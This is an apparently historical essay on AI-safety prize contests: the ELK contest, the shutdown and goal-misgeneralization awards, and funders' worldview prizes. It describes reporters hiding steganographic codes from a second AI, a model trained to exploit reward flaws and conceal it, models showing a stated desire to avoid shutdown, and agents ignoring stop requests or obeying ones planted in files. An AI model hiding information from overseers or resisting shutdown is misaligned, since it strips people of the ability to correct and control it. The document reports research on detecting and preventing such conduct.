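### What an entry had to survive

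For the contest, the center turned this game into a success criterion. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the situations that had made earlier methods fail. For example, translating the predictor's concepts could be arbitrarily complicated, simulating a human could be comparatively easy, and some tampering could remain undetectable forever. Entrants had to propose a method that worked even when all nine held at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent. Any entry that met this criterion would receive at least $5,000, even if the center immediately found a new counterexample.

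The judges could apply this rule without knowing what a solution would look like. For example, somebody might propose penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a person is more complicated than translating. The center's list already includes situations where translating is more complicated, so the penalty would favour the wrong reporter and the proposal would fail. The Berlin Academy's judges had to decide whether an essay on infinity was clear and rigorous enough, but the center's judges could ask more narrowly what they would have to add to their list to defeat a proposal. Other people could check their reasoning.

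The rule still left the center a good deal of discretion, as the announcement acknowledged, because the center had to decide whether a counterexample was really new. Some entrants, for instance, proposed letting the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read. The counterexample to this had the same structure as one in the 2021 report but was not technically the same, and the judges found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize.

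Prizes above $5,000 also depended on judgement. The center offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered, if the proposal seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. It offered intermediate sums for promising approaches it already knew, new counterexamples and useful clarifications. It could also publish further counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to overcome, so a proposal that would have qualified in January might fail in February. Unlike John Harrison, entrants knew from the start that the requirements could become stricter.

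A more basic limitation is that the rule measures only how well a method works in the worst case. A method that would work in every likely situation could fail, while one too expensive to use might do better, although the center wanted solutions that added little to the cost of training. The center warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of an entry's value.

### Answers that help a second AI

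The largest group of winning entries started from a difference between the two reporters, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. If a safe diamond and a stolen one produce identical videos, the human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the direct translator's answers differ. A trainer might therefore try to reward answers that reveal more than the video does.

Rewarding a reporter only for varied answers doesn't work. The reporter could use the predictor's internal numbers as random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable. Its answers would vary without being any more truthful. The center had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

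Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that were useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI reads the answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way from input to output. In symbols, the reporter could receive the reward

*reward = −‖z − R(a)‖²*

where *z* is the list of activations, *a* the reporter's answers, and *R(a)* the second AI's reconstruction. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward. Suppose a video shows the diamond in place, but there is an even chance that a thief has taken it. An honest answer gives the second AI one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. The human simulator always answers "yes", which adds nothing to the video.

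The counterexample to this is steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A reporter could use "The diamond is on the pedestal" to signal one thing and "On the pedestal is the diamond" to signal another. Ten such choices could encode any of 1,024 messages without changing the meaning of any answer. Even yes-or-no answers can carry a code if people are unsure of the truth. If thieves succeed one time in 100, an honest answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, whereas a code that used "yes" and "no" equally often would carry a full bit. A dishonest reporter could then earn a higher reward than an honest one.

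The center thought a reporter could essentially always hide messages in these ways, so the counterexample required no substantial new assumption. Entries that this counterexample defeated received an honourable mention worth $1,000.

Stronger entries tried to close these loopholes. Some removed variations in wording or allowed only a few answers. Others required answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

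A reporter might still get around these repairs by telling a false but consistent story. Many different events could produce the same video, so the choice among them can serve as a code. As an extreme case, the center imagined a reporter that encoded information in claims about the dark side of the moon, which nothing in the vault would contradict. Trainers could ban irrelevant questions, but if they suspect tampering, many relevant details remain uncertain, including whether any tampering took place. Ten independent details with two believable versions each would again allow 1,024 messages.

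The center was not sure that a reporter could construct such stories efficiently, but it had to assume so to defeat the repaired proposals. It considered this a substantial additional assumption, so these entries won prizes of at least $5,000. An entry's award therefore depended on how much the breaker had to assume. The rule did not specify how large an assumption had to be to count, so a judge who considered flexible stories as easy to exploit as flexible wording could have given both groups $1,000.

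In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar describe one of the winning entries. Their predictor had to make its forecasts by asking the reporter questions, so any understanding it needed would have to come from answers in human terms. They acknowledged that the model might smuggle in hidden information, or just ask the reporter what the input had been. They suggested penalising long, unpredictable or unnatural answers, though this would make the predictions somewhat worse. In the comments, the response to a question about steganography was that simple penalties would not prevent the harder version of the problem. Another entrant, whose reporter passed notes to itself, agreed in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* that hidden information was his proposal's biggest flaw.

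### How similar the entries were

The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first half of the contest and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize had paid out in four rounds. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800.

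The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and they wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Their list of winners shows the same pattern. The table counts a team as one winner and counts a person listed under two approaches twice.

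| Approach | Why it might favour honesty | What could defeat it | Winners listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answers useful to a second AI | Honest answers carry more information | Messages hidden in believable false stories | 16 |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | The two reporters need different parts of it | Predicting a person's belief may take fewer parts than finding the truth | 6 |
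| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors | A small update should preserve honesty | A predictor may start to model the world in a completely new way | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | Compression removes what a human simulator needs | The best compression may itself involve simulating a human | 2 |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly | An honest reporter may have to do so too | 1 |
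| Change the predictor's state and check that the new answers make sense | Honest answers should change in a sensible way | The reporter may detect the change and invent suitable answers | 1 |

Sam Marks received $20,000 in the first half of the contest and was the only winner listed for the idea of requiring similar answers in similar situations. Suppose a thief hides each theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and halving the time with each attempt. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, but the human simulator would report only the ninth, so a trainer could penalise such sudden changes in its answers.

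To apply the penalty, the trainer needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is how close the predictor's activations are. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly after a small change in the activations.

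The convergence is weak evidence that the center's researchers had missed few obvious ideas, because the entrants had all been directed to the same report and the same advice about promising directions. They also could not know which unpublished ideas the center had already considered. The unawarded $50,000 prize is better evidence about novelty, because the center had reserved it for approaches its researchers had not thought of.

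The center admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologised for mistakes it had no doubt made but did not plan to correct them because of the time it would take. Khan's complaint about uncorrected errors therefore applies here, even though the center explained its counterexamples in unusual detail.

### Twenty to thirty hours

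Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 for his proposals, but he was ineligible because he was on the center's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including understanding the report. A good amount of that time felt like leisure, and he did some of the thinking on walks. He had almost no formal technical education, although he had discussed AI safety at length with Christiano and others. He did not expect his ideas to lead to substantive progress on alignment. He had mainly wanted to understand why the problem was hard, and he thought he had succeeded.

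If other entrants spent as long as Karnofsky, the center paid an average of about $46 to $70 per hour of work. That figure is uncertain because it relies on one entrant's estimate, but the estimate suggests that a capable outsider could make a serious attempt in his spare time. The center also reduced the uncertainty about winning by letting people email an outline and, if the staff had time, telling them whether it was likely to qualify. The organisers warned that they might close the contest early, which put off one reader, but they accepted entries until the middle of February.

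The center said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, which helps explain why it paid for ideas it already had. It also gave $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people for existing proposals. One early recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder.

Another recipient of a retroactive prize asked the center to give a quarter of his money to Scott Viteri. He estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier comment of Viteri's. He divided the credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the idea is worth 1 with both people's contributions, it is worth ½ with the recipient's alone and 0 with Viteri's comment alone. The recipient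 adds ½ if he comes first and 1 if he comes second, an average of ¾. Viteri adds 0 if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, an average of ¼. The recipient believed that the center had followed his suggestion. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

### The center's later research

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. That November, Christiano described a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He proposed finding an explanation of why the predictor normally forecasts a video in which the diamond looks safe. If it forecasts such a video for some other reason, the trainers should suspect tampering. This approach would need a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, but not a reporter that could answer questions.

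In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, discussed the center's attempt to supply one by formalising heuristic reasoning in mathematics. For example, somebody estimating how often two events happen together can multiply their separate frequencies, then revise the result if they find a connection between the events.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, credits Christiano and the center with identifying the problem. Experiments with simpler versions of anomaly detection had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods based on how a model reached its output did not consistently beat simpler ones based only on activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors distinguished unusual cases from normal ones very well on some tasks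 but not on others. These tests did not settle whether the center's more ambitious version could work, because nobody had a method for finding the explanations it required.

Explanation has remained the center's main subject. By 2026 its work revolved around what the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the Matching Sampling Principle. This principle has led to a series of concrete mathematical problems, and the center has offered bounties for some of its mathematical questions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was running the center again and that Jacob Hilton, one of the contest's winners, would remain its vice-president of research.

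Christiano is now betting on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour. He puts the center's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Other researchers studied real language models, where they could often arrange to know the hidden information in advance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the direct translator and the human simulator to describe the problem. It also summarises a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues, who found, without training on labelled answers, patterns in models' activations that were related to whether a statement was true. Their result supports the assumption that a model can contain knowledge it does not express,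 but it doesn't show that the same patterns would reveal facts no human could check.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets and asked a weaker model to discover them. The weaker model succeeded significantly more often when it received information from tools that examined the secret-keeper's internal workings. The tools gave no benefit on the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret, so the useful information came from that training.

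The work closest to the contest came from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another model's activations in English, and a further model to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. They minimised

*‖h − R(d)‖²*

where *h* is the list of activations and *R(d)* the reconstruction from the description *d*. This is nearly the scheme that most of the contest's winners proposed, with a free description in place of answers to questions. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

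The descriptions were useful in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated. On seven of 16 evaluations, the model never mentioned being evaluated, but descriptions from more than 5 percent of its transcripts referred to a test. They also audited a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide it. Automated auditors found the root cause more often with the descriptions, and could find it without access to the model's training data.

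Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on wording. But paraphrasing preserves a description's claims, so it would not remove a code that relied on believable false claims, as in the contest's harder counterexample.

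The descriptions contained many false claims. One named a specific source on Korean history that the text had not mentioned. Removing false claims that fitted the subject harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, so some false claims helped the second model. This could be harmless, because naming a Korean source also conveys that the text is about Korea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes that looked deliberate, but thought that enough training would probably produce them.

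Later tests give reasons for both confidence and doubt. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B inferred hidden attributes from a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) considers the objection that such methods merely reconstruct the text the model has read. It compared three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The same text led to three different answers, so the text alone could not explain them.

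However, a description can identify a set of activations without explaining what they mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by the researcher Slava Chalnev. Its descriptions could be used to pick the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at determining what they represented. The center had anticipated this kind of problem when it objected that answers could be useful to a second AI without being honest.

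### Whether the 2026 method came from the contest

The Anthropic paper does not link its method to any contest entry. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method during a fellowship at the company. The acknowledgements also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed a similar system in 2023. The paper describes Chalnev's system as an independent invention. The paper's last author, Samuel Marks, is probably the Sam Marks who won $20,000, but he won for the entry about similar situations.

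The contest entrants therefore had the idea several years earlier, but it probably spread little from them, since others rediscovered it independently. Turning it into a working method also required a preparatory step that the entries had not supplied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on readable summaries written by Claude, because without this step some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise describes this preparation as a safeguard against descriptions that only the second model can use.

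## The AI Alignment Awards on goal misgeneralization and shutdown, 2022–2023

In November 2022, a project called AI Alignment Awards opened two contests, one on goal misgeneralization and one on the shutdown problem. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on either problem, though the organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Unlike the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which had closed nine months earlier, these contests had no list of counterexamples that proposals had to survive.

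An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, often ignoring the coin on the way, because it had learned to go right.

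The shutdown problem arises because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But an agent that expects to do better by its own standards when it is off might misbehave so that people switch it off.

### The judges and their critics

The organisers mainly wanted newcomers, so they asked for only 500 words at first and planned to request longer versions of promising entries. Students and other junior researchers would screen the entries if there were many. The senior judges were Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Nate Soares of MIRI, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and Langosco, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. Soares had co-written the 2015 paper that posed the shutdown problem.

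An old version of the rules, which the organisers had posted by mistake, gave half the marks for addressing a core problem or otherwise advancing alignment, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. An entrant could therefore score well with a proposal that failed if she could explain why.

A commenter named Jan counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four judges. He thought the judges could do the job well, but that outsiders would conclude the alignment community had plenty of money and no senior machine-learning researcher willing to take it seriously. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy". Bowman was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had a partly quantifiable rubric and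 a more varied panel.

The organisers replied that few people had thought hard about these two problems, and that they had chosen the judges from those few. They would have preferred precise criteria but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write them.

Koen Holtman, who had worked on shutdown for years, also criticised the panel, but his comments supported the organisers on this last point. He considered the technical problem mostly solved and listed papers with mathematical proofs, several of them his own. Another commenter replied that solving a toy problem does not solve it for real systems, where the hard part is getting training to produce the right behaviour. People who disagree about whether a problem is already solved are unlikely to agree on a test for new solutions.

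### What won

The organisers extended the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023 and received 118 submissions. Akash (2023) announced the results in July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Langosco had moved to the first round of judging, which left Soares, Ngo and Wentworth to judge the second.

| Winner | Prize | Main idea | Judge's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | Agents learn a goal that normally leads to the intended one, as evolution gave people love for their children instead of a desire to spread genes | Wentworth: strong understanding, but not a particularly promising proposal |
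| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Simplify an agent's workings step by step until people can test them exhaustively | Ngo: rough, with ideas that could be promising |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | People can predict one another's preferences because values have a hierarchy, and AI could use it too | Wentworth: new to him, with little technical development |
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Give agents incomplete preferences about when they shut down | Soares: a great start that needed distilling |
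| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | Two desirable conditions on an agent's preferences are incompatible | Soares: a useful tool for analysing proposals |
| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | $6,000 | Use language models to write tests of other models' behaviour | Ngo: limited tests that provide useful data |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Make shutdown valuable to an agent by correcting its beliefs before redeploying it | Ngo: probably needs ways to find a model's latent beliefs |

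The first three entries were about goal misgeneralization and the other four were about shutdown. The organisers also reported five honourable mentions of $1,000, though they listed six recipients. The seven main prizes totalled $61,000, and the largest was less than a sixth of the advertised maximum. Open Philanthropy records $75,000 of support for the shutdown contest.

The results partly support the concern about a small circle. Perez had advised the project, so his three colleagues shared their team's prize without him. They would almost certainly have produced their entry, a study with 154 sets of test questions, without the contest. The study found that training on human feedback increased the models' stated desire to avoid shutdown. Nobody can tell how many established researchers stayed away because of the panel. But the judges were candid about weak proposals, and academic journals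 later published work based on the judges' top-ranked entry.

### Snyder's impossible pair

Snyder's result is short enough to reconstruct. He asked for an agent that meets two conditions:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score.
- If one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it does not, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown.

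An agent that breaks the second condition may sacrifice some of its score to influence shutdown. These invented figures show how the conditions conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 90% | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

The second condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the first makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so the agent has no best choice among the four. Soares suggested asking which condition any proposed solution gives up, and why.

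### Thornley's theorem and his way round it

Thornley, a philosopher, wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His later post *The Shutdown Problem* shows the difficulty with a simple theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If it is indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option.

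An agent that makes money for its owner could earn $5 before an early shutdown, or $8 or $9 before a late one. A useful agent prefers $9 to $8 when the timing is the same. If it is indifferent between the early $5 and the late $8, it must prefer the late $9 to the early $5, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. It can therefore be indifferent between the early $5 and at most one of the late amounts. A useful agent needs many such preferences for more money over less, and each makes it harder for the agent not to care when it shuts down.

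The contest entry had two more general theorems, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, has three. These three cover agents that meet weaker conditions than those Soares and colleagues assumed in 2015. They suggest that such agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value.

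Thornley's solution is to drop completeness. A person may have no preference between being an accountant and being a clown, and may still have none if the accountant's job pays an extra $1,000 a year. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. He proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two courses of action that end in shutdown at different times, while keeping their preferences between courses that end at the same time. In the example, the agent would still prefer the late $9 to the late $8, but it would have no preference between either and the early $5.

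He has also proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent will never accept a worse result at every possible shutdown time just to change when shutdown is likely to happen. He calls this Neutrality. People then only have to make sure that interfering with the button always gives the agent a worse result, whenever shutdown happens. Neutrality is close to Snyder's second condition, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality without circular preferences must sometimes break the first by failing to choose the higher expected score between actions with the same chance of shutdown.

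### Training an agent not to care

Thornley's training method reduces the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. The agent faces the same situation many times, and on attempt *i* it receives

*reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × score/m*

where *λ* is between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the best possible score for the chosen length. Dividing by *m* means that a longer run earns no extra reward merely because it allows a higher score. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one four times out of four. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.81, while switching multiplies it by about 1.23. The agent does best by dividing its choices evenly and then performing as well as it can at whichever length it has chosen.

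Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used this reward to train simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks on grids and to language models. In the grid experiments, the agents scored 11 to 17 percent better in new mazes than agents trained with a conventional reward, measured against the best possible score for the length they had chosen.

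The language models were trained on choices between short and long assignments. The harder test gave them a way to influence shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75 percent, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises expected score would write the script. A neutral model would not write it, because the script makes the work worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

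The October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these shares of answers that paid to influence shutdown:

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, Thornley's reward | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, Thornley's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
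| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training clearly moved all four models in the intended direction but did not make them neutral. On the main test, every model still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds of its answers or more. The models also only picked from written options, and their choices had no real consequences. The results in the earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* looked much better, with the average probability that Qwen3-8B would influence shutdown falling from 0.62 to 0.30. Cullen and colleagues then found that the order of the options explained part of such results, so they repeated the work with larger models and shuffled options.

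### Objections to incomplete preferences

Wentworth, one of the contest's judges, and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to make choices that leave them plainly worse off. Someone who can't decide between accounting and clowning might trade a $61,000 accounting job for a clown's job, then trade that for the same accounting job at $60,000. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen replies with theorems showing that agents with preferential gaps can avoid such losses, for example by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. A critic responded that such an agent might commit early to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then defend the plan. Petersen convincingly answers the narrow charge of irrationality but leaves open how the agent's earlier choices would affect its later behaviour.

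In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to both the theorem and the remedy. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares what people want could likewise treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley is concerned with agents whose goals have gone wrong in training, which may not care what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still care about a warning of catastrophe. This weakens the theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely, but a safeguard is still useful if training might fail.

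Thorstad objects to the remedy, arguing that a neutral agent gives up too much. If pressing a button lengthens the run and so lets the agent collect more coins, the agent still presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect. This is a real drawback, but people can extend a run themselves when they want more work from the agent. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, but his group has not tested this yet.

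Neutrality also doesn't rule out an agent creating other agents that resist shutdown. The authors answer that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. Ryan Carey, commenting on the awards, preferred a different target, proposed in his paper *Human Control* (2023), which also requires that the human overseer remain able to tell when to ask for shutdown.

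### How new the idea was

Economists had studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, and *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* cites work from 2005 onwards on how agents with such preferences can make a series of choices. Thornley's use of incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem appears to have been new in his entry. Thornley (2025) calls this kind of work constructive decision theory because it uses simple conditions from philosophy and economics to design AI. It is unclear whether he began it for the prize, but the contest called for this kind of analysis, and his was the top entry a year before the journal article appeared.

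Other researchers have since taken up the shutdown problem in Thornley's terms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines it by nearly the same three requirements and also favours incomplete preferences. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, cites Thornley's theorems and concludes that regulators should rely on controls outside the agent, because nothing inside the agent can guarantee that it will stop. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which apply only to agents that meet certain conditions. Thornley used the theorems to look for a condition that designers could drop.

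### Measuring shutdown in 2026

Bowman's preference for measurable criteria looks more practical now. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They tested seven current models 63,000 times and gave them a tool for checking that a request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst result, 11.7 percent on the second set. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine but kept working.

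These rates depend heavily on what counts as a proper request. In a smaller run without the checking tool, Fable 5's failure rate on the second set of tasks rose from zero to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop in files or query results. An agent should ignore such requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times out of 32 and Fable 5 stopped once. A contest that rewarded obedience alone would have favoured agents that anyone could switch off.

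The organisers were therefore right that the problem needed a clearer definition in 2022, and the entry they ranked highest supplied part of it. A contest scored partly by measurement might still have been possible, since Perez's team was already measuring models' outputs about shutdown. But those measurements could not have been used to score Snyder's proof or Thornley's theorems, which described agents that nobody had yet trained.

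## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI risk

Two months before AI Alignment Awards opened, the Future Fund had offered much larger prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, expected those views to guide hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. On 23 September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, published three of them as probabilities and offered the prizes for changing those probabilities.

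### The Future Fund's thresholds

By artificial general intelligence (AGI), Beckstead meant AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap programs able to do any human job.

| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will humanity lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
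| Will AGI arrive by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2100? | 60% | 30% | No prize |

There were also prizes of $15,000 to $200,000 for useful work that left the probabilities short of a threshold.

The thresholds for the larger prizes were not equally hard to reach. A judge who follows the rules of probability updates by

*new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence*

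where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. A probability of 15 percent means odds of 15 to 85. An argument had to triple those odds to reach 35 percent, but only divide them by 2.3 to reach 7 percent. For $1.5 million, it had to multiply them by more than 17 or divide them by more than 5.7. An entrant who thought the fund too worried could therefore win with weaker evidence than one who thought it too relaxed.

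One reader explained why it made sense to pay mainly for large changes. Suppose a funder divides its money equally between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, then becomes one percentage point more confident that AGI will come early. It moves about 1 percent of its money, and that money does about 1 percent more good. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar is ten times as large, so the change is worth about a hundred times as much. Another reader noticed that thresholds encourage one-sided essays, because someone with evidence in both directions would do better to present only one side.

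### A criterion only the judge can observe

Beckstead could state this success criterion to the percentage point, but only he could know whether an entry had met it. He would also have had to pay at least $500,000 if he admitted a large error. He acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in the field would admit that the spending was a mistake. He planned to have some of the entries reviewed by superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting short-term events. They could recommend $200,000 or more for an entrant whom the fund had wrongly passed over. Otherwise the fund kept as much discretion as the Berlin Academy's juries. It did not promise to read every entry or explain its decisions, and it allowed no appeals.

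The criterion also made an essay's value depend on what Beckstead already believed. He named the reports that had persuaded him, but several readers still could not tell which points would change his mind. One reader argued that academic reviewers had severely criticised some of these reports, with little effect, though another thought this exaggerated the criticism.

Other readers objected that the three questions left out some of the most useful arguments. Beckstead had said that the fund might be working on the wrong aspects of AI, but showing this would not necessarily have changed any of the three probabilities. The same was true of an argument that alignment would cost a tenth of what the fund expected. The fund replied that it wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

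The contest never reached its deadline of 23 December. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a personal note to his announcement, saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. In such cases, the entrant's inequality must also include the chance that the sponsor will still have the money.

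Some of the work is still listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, which collects essays that their authors tagged for the contest, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The tag does not show that she wrote the essay because of the prize.

### Open Philanthropy's replacement

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) opened its own AI Worldviews Contest so that the earlier entrants' effort would not go to waste. It offered $225,000 in prizes, split among six winners. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

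Open Philanthropy published the range of probabilities across its panel, whereas the Future Fund had published one person's. Panellists put the probability of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent, and the probability of catastrophe at roughly 5 to 50 percent. A good argument for 25 percent could therefore raise one judge's estimate and lower another's. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their entries to any one of them.

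The contest also had no thresholds. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges gave each essay from 0 to 10 points on two criteria, and the highest totals won:

*score = 0.67 × change in the judge's beliefs + 0.33 × clarification of the concepts*

An essay with 4 points for changing beliefs and 9 for clarification would beat one with 6 and 4. The rules set no minimum score, so an essay could win without changing anyone's mind much.

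All the judges were employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy, and David Thorstad argued for a broader panel. He thought a group with strong and unusual views about AI was likely to reinforce them by judging the essays itself. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the concern about groupthink but replied that outsiders would find it harder to represent the views the contest was meant to change. An outside panel would probably be better at finding good arguments, but it could not report whether Open Philanthropy's staff had changed their minds.

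### The winners, and whose views had moved

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these six:

| Prize | Winner | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
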